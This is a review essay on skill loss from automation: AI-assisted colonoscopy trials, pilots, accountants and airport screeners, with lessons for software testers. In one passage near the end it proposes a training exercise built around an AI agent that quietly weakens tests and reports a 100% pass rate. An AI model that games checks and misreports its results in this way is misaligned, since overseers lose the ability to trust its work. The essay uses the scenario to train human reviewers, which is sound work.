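Even if the fall was real, it seems too fast to be the loss of an expert's skill. The analysis included 734 colonoscopies with AI, which is about 39 per doctor, on top of a share of those the researchers left out. A few dozen examinations seem unlikely to erode an ability that took thousands to build, so a change in attention is a more plausible explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who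 can rely on the AI to spot polyps may put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading.

Someone whose attention has drifted may need only a reminder that the tool is off, while someone who has lost skill needs practice. The Polish figures can't distinguish between these two problems. According to an article on the website of The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They are more cautious in their published reply to the letters, where they say that the study generates hypotheses and that better trials must determine whether the effect is genuine.

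### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

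| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI during the "after" period | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| Average AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor | About 39 | About 181 (experienced), 93 (less experienced) |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
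| Rate before and after | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI (39.5%), but that gain did not clearly last after they stopped using it. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it (26.7% compared with 28.3%). This weakens the study as a test of deskilling, because they may never have come to rely on a tool that didn't help them. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors disliked the AI's alert sound and that experienced ones may have been less keen on the software.

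The apparent rise in the less experienced doctors' detection rate comes mostly from a change in how the colonoscopies were divided among them. Three of the seven, who had relatively low detection rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If every doctor had done the same share of colonoscopies as in the first phase, the group's rate would have gone from 31.9% to about 30%, which agrees with the odds ratio of 1.03.

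That odds ratio adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more common, so they could have hidden a fall in skill. The experienced doctors' patients changed less, but they included fewer people returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer, who are the most likely to have polyps. That would lower the detection rate, so the experienced doctors' small drop is even weaker evidence of deskilling.

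The less experienced group's result is also hard to interpret because their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve. A flat result could mean that AI had no effect or that it held back learning they would otherwise have done. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies, which favours the first explanation for doctors already past that point. Telling the two apart would require a comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI, as would measuring Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect. Neither this trial nor the Polish study had such a group.

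### How far the two studies disagree

The margins of error in the Polish and Norwegian studies overlap, even though the studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. For a doctor who starts at about 28%, the Polish interval is a fall of 2 to 11 percentage points. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. A fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p = 0.07 for the difference between the two odds ratios, so the disagreement could be due to chance.

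If the studies do disagree, their different endpoints may explain why. AI mostly helps doctors find very small growths, so doctors may also stop looking for those. The Polish study would count a tiny adenoma, while the Norwegian one ignored any polyp under 5 mm. Doctors also judged size by eye, so a 4 mm polyp rounded up to 5 mm would be counted. Both studies could be right if AI makes doctors less careful about small growths and has no effect on larger ones.

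Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors had time to recover, since their last phase came on average about four months after the AI phase.

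A third study makes the timing explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, doctors kept working both with and without AI. The researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from matched patients, half of them with AI, and used a running total to track whether detection rose or fell in each group of doctors. When working without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

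Doctors' growing experience over the three years could have masked some deskilling. The study also covers a single hospital and excludes beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, points out that developers of the AI were on the research team. It also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced ones.

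A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would resemble the result in code review, where reviewers with GPT-4's help reported more problems but no more of the planted ones. However, an invasive cancer is presumably harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the difference in cancers may have arisen because sicker patients went to the rooms without AI despite the matching.

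One endoscopy study found a fall in doctors' performance and two did not, but none of them can separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. The Polish result should be taken seriously because being wrong about it would lead to deaths, but it is too weak to show that AI reduces doctors' skill by a fifth in three months. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI for set periods in random order.

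### What clinicians fear

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skill. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists from ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as cameras. Of these, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode existing skills, and 83% that it would stop trainees from developing them.

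These specialists were mostly not describing their own experience, because AI is still uncommon in their field. Only 38% already knew the term "automation bias", but 81% considered it relevant after reading the questionnaire's definition. Such answers partly reflect how reasonable a statement sounds. Marchi and Corbetta say they measured opinion, not ability. But they call the Polish study a prospective demonstration of deskilling, although it analysed existing records and its own authors say it needs confirmation. If surveys cite a tentative finding as proof and later articles cite those surveys, the evidence will seem stronger even though no more doctors have been tested.

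The surveys are more useful for showing what clinicians would accept. Of the lung specialists, 84% wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported rules such as a minimum number of procedures without it. Testers might well accept similar measures, though nobody in this survey had yet been made to give up a tool they relied on.

### From polyps to software faults

The evidence about attention carries over best to testing. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A tester who approves generated tests also sees mostly acceptable work, with an occasional serious mistake that looks much like the rest. Long runs of correct suggestions give both good reason to trust the next one. Dratsch and colleagues found that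 expertise reduced the harm from wrong AI suggestions but didn't prevent it, which should worry a company that relies on its senior testers to catch wrong expected values.

The Polish clinics' method would also work in testing. A company could switch its tool off on randomly chosen days and compare what testers find with and without it. If the company also recorded what testers found before it introduced the tool, it could see whether their unaided results changed. It could also use a better measure than the adenoma detection rate, because it could plant faults and know exactly how many each tester missed. Reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of faults found would take roughly 400 chances to find a fault in each period, such as 20 testers with 20 faults each, and more if testers differ widely.

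Checks are easier to repeat in software testing than in medicine. A doctor usually gets one look, and a missed adenoma stays in the bowel until the next colonoscopy, which may be years away. A company can have a second tester examine the same program the next day, and can rerun its tests after every change for almost nothing. A lapse of attention therefore does less harm in testing, provided that somebody does look again. Rerunning the tests is not enough, because the faulty test at €50 would pass every time.

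Faults are also far more varied than adenomas. A polyp detector looks for one kind of object, and a laboratory can check the doctor's judgement by examining the tissue. The wrong postage, the missing card button and the badly chosen retry settings do not look alike. Whether something is a fault depends on what the software is supposed to do, and often only the customer can say. Medical trials of AI on more open-ended problems are scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomized trial, in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Diagnosing written cases is closer to a tester's reasoning than detecting polyps is, and the result suggests that people may fail to benefit from a tool that is better at the task than they are. The trial gives no evidence about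 the doctors' skill afterwards.

The largest difference between endoscopy and software testing is how much work the tool takes over. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera, watches the whole examination and decides what to remove, so even one who always uses AI gets a good deal of practice. A test generator can choose the inputs, work out the expected results and run the tests, leaving the tester only to approve them. If deskilling comes from lack of practice, testers could lose more skill than endoscopists, and a reassuring result from Norway would be weak evidence that testers will keep their skills. Testers who work out the expected results before looking at the tool's would get practice much more like the endoscopists'.

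## Evidence from aviation, accounting and security screening

The studies of endoscopists covered at most three years of AI use. Airline pilots have relied on automation for most of their careers, and one group of accountants relied on it until they could no longer do part of their job. Airlines and airports have also spent many years trying to keep people skilled and alert.

### Pilots without their automation

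Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. On average, the pilots had flown 17,844 hours, 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next. The experiment took about five hours per pilot and used an airport most of them had never flown to. A second pilot carried out routine instructions but gave no advice.

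The pilots could still fly by hand. When they did so during arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in about 10% of cases, compared with 2% on autopilot, though this difference could be due to chance. They had the most trouble when the aircraft was partly automated. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when the throttle was automatic, compared with 2 of 32 when they controlled it themselves.

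Navigating without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons and work out from a chart where they were and what came next. All but one still knew how to tune the equipment, but only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent that they had just read from the chart and said aloud, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

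Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly turning off the system that normally announces them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
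| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to stalling |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but noticing it was not always enough to handle it well. Five never looked at another altimeter, although the cockpit had a working one, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

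The altimeter fault resembles a generated test that expects €5 postage on a €50 order. The tester has to notice that the figure is odd, look up the rule and decide whether the figure or the rule is wrong. Casner told Inside Science, a news service, that keeping a picture of the flight in mind is "flat-out intellectual work". Keeping track of what a program should do is intellectual work too. Handling an aircraft steadily has no close counterpart in testing. The nearest may be typing test code or operating a test tool, which a tester can probably relearn quickly.

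The experiment has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show that they got worse. They had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, while none ever practised navigating by beacons alone. Casner and colleagues describe an older study that avoids both problems. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues reported training pilots, stopping them from flying for four months and testing them again. Hand-eye skills mostly survived, but the ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight got significantly worse. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still monitor the automation.

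Watching the computer navigate may give pilots some practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots lose their skill if they daydream while the computer navigates instead of following along mentally. But they measured daydreaming and errors in the same sessions, so the pilots may just have been distracted that day.

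### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept track of fixed assets such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years. Finnish rules allow a company to deduct one amount in its accounts and a different amount for tax. If it deducts €10,000 a year for a machine in its accounts but only €8,000 for tax, somebody has to keep track of the difference, which grows by €2,000 a year.

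Specialised software did this for the firm and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The 2018 paper says they had used the old software for over a decade, and Lenharo repeats this. But *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, says the software was introduced in 2008, seven years before it was replaced.

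The accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report some of the deductions. They had also forgotten that differences between accounts and tax had to be allocated to the right assets, which the old software had always done. After the switch nobody did this, and the firm found out only when its balance sheets stopped matching and the tax agency and clients began asking questions. By then, two years of allocations were missing. The accountants had been asked what the new system should include, but they couldn't list functions they didn't know the old one performed.

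Nobody noticed the loss earlier because the software was so reliable. The tax office and the auditors had no complaints about its reports, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. If the tax office had a question, the software had usually prepared an answer, which one accountant simply copied. The software could also show how it reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. Explanations can teach people only if they read them. Crowston and Bolici cite a system by Arnold and colleagues whose explanations did improve novices' skills.

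The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on. That person left soon after the switch. At least one of the remaining accountants had never done the task by hand, so the software had kept her from learning the skill in the first place.

By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They had studied the tax rules, solved cases together, written manuals and worked out the old software's logic from its reports and spreadsheets. The firm made training compulsory and paid the old supplier's consultants to help with the hardest cases. The consultants knew Finnish tax law well because it is the same for every firm. A company that gave up a test agent might find recovery harder, because no supplier would know the rules specific to that company, such as a shop's postage rules.

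### How reliance feeds on itself

The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, and explains the loss as a cycle:

1. The task is a burden. Accountants can reduce it slowly, by working attentively and getting better, or immediately, by handing it to the software.
2. The software does the job well, so they rely on it more.
3. Nothing goes wrong, so they become complacent.
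4. They stop following what the software does, keeping up with the rules and checking the results.
5. Their skill fades, and they don't notice because they never need it.
6. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder, which gives them more reason to rely on the software and returns them to step 2.

Managers add to the problem because they see little reason to insist on training when reliance on automation makes a department more productive, and staff then pay even less attention. At this firm, most accountants could skip outside training, and nobody checked what they knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think step 4 is the best place to intervene. They add that strict professional standards, such as those in hospitals, could force an organisation to maintain skills even when its managers are complacent.

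Testers who approve generated tests could go through the same steps. However, the accounting software followed fixed rules and hardly ever made a mistake, while today's test generators make enough mistakes that testers still see the need to check. As the tools improve, testers will see fewer mistakes and could become more complacent.

This one case shows that experienced staff can lose a skill for which they are legally responsible without anyone noticing, but not how often or how quickly this happens. Some of the trouble may also have come from the unfamiliar new system and the departure of the firm's expert. Nobody tested the accountants' skills at any stage, so the evidence is what people remembered in interviews, and only four of those people had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally, and they would have had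 no reason to write a paper about deskilling if the firm's staff had kept their skills.

The cycle is less certain than the loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted it from an existing model of how quick fixes make problems worse, and fitted it to this firm. Professional accountants who reviewed the adapted model found it useful, but their review didn't test whether each step causes the next. The 2018 paper suggests a better test, comparing firms that kept the same software with similar firms that gave it up.

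### Practice by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand or in a simulator, and airlines use both. Many let pilots turn off the automation occasionally, and recurrent training refreshes skills that pilots rarely use. Regulators also limit how long a pilot can go without flying. The limit is shorter for flying on instruments (six months) than for flying by sight without passengers (almost two years), because instrument flying demands more of the skills that fade quickly.

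Mengelkoch's study supports practice, since skills clearly declined after four months without it. The 747 experiment gives less support for the practice pilots actually get. Recent practice was not significantly associated with how well they flew the arrival or the approach. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the three instrument faults no better than the other nine.

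A comparison of groups of seven and nine could easily miss a sizeable benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. They still recommend more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, and cite a 1999 study by Taylor and colleagues as evidence that a simulator on an ordinary computer might be enough. They don't say how much practice a pilot would need.

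### Fake threats in real luggage

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even trained screeners and radiologists. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

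The idea of inserting fake targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspectors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) gives several reasons for using it: screeners see threats more often, their performance can be measured, and they get feedback that they would otherwise hardly ever get.

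The evidence is strongest for using fake threats to measure screeners' skill. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation (0.31) between scores on the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

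A screener's score becomes reasonably reliable after about 100 fakes, provided that screeners miss more than a tenth of them. At that point its reliability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows:

*new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

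Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the number of fakes used for the new score divided by the number used for the current one. When a score affects somebody's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 fakes and reaching 0.9 about 390.

Fakes can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed posts about every 20 minutes.

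It is harder to know whether fakes help screeners catch more real threats, because the airport study had no comparison group that worked without them. The best evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 25 of 250 displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays and revealed the answer after each, students missed fewer of the original 25 targets (p < 0.001) and raised hardly any false alarms. They also took slightly longer to decide that a display had no T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

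This benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

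The experiment also added targets at a much higher rate than airports do. For about half of the students, every extra display contained a T, so a quarter of all the displays they saw had a target. Airports add fake threats to at most 4% of bags. That is still far more than the share of bags with real threats, which is almost zero, but the experiment doesn't show that it is enough.

Other remedies have done worse. The same paper describes experiments in which people still missed rare targets even when researchers made them wait before answering or showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Making testers wait ten seconds before they can approve a generated test probably wouldn't help much either.

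### What testers could borrow

A company could plant wrong tests among the generated ones, record which ones its testers approve, and tell them immediately whether they were right. The system would have to remove every planted test automatically to keep it out of the permanent suite. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed to add fake threats to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a tester who reviews 100 generated tests a day would see about three planted ones a day and 100 in seven weeks.

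Twenty planted faults per tester would be enough to measure a team of 20, but not to judge an individual tester. If testers differ as much as screeners do, a tester's score based on 20 faults would have a reliability of only about 0.3.

The choice of faults matters. Mutation tools can easily plant thousands of changed comparison signs, but the letter experiments suggest that testers would then get better mainly at spotting changed signs. They might be no more likely to notice a missing test or a misread requirement. A company could get more varied examples from faults its customers have reported.

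Planted faults in a tool's output measure automation bias, so a company that wants to detect lost skill also needs periods without the tool. These periods would give testers practice, and the pilot experiment suggests that the time is better spent on choosing inputs, working out expected results and tracing failures than on typing test code. The company would need to schedule this practice, because people seldom keep it up voluntarily. Only two of the 16 pilots ever turned off all their flying aids to maintain their skills. Even scheduled practice may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without AI and found fewer adenomas in them than before.

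Rehearsing failures would be the equivalent of simulator training. Some software companies already break parts of their systems on purpose, in exercises often called "game days", to see how staff respond. An exercise could give testers a set of tests that an agent has quietly weakened, along with the agent's report of a 100% pass rate. For engineers, a company could use the 90 failures in *SREGym*, which Clark and colleagues built to test AI agents. The failures would need to vary, or staff might learn to recognise only the ones they had rehearsed.

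It is unclear whether any company has tried these methods on testers for long enough to see an effect on their skill. The EvoSuite and code review experiments used planted faults only to measure people during a few hours of work. The metacognitive feedback that reduced reliance on AI was tested on people practising fractions. A company could run a trial by giving planted faults to a random half of its testers for six months and then testing everyone with the AI tool off. The final test should use different kinds of fault from the planted ones, to show whether testers had become better at finding faults in general.
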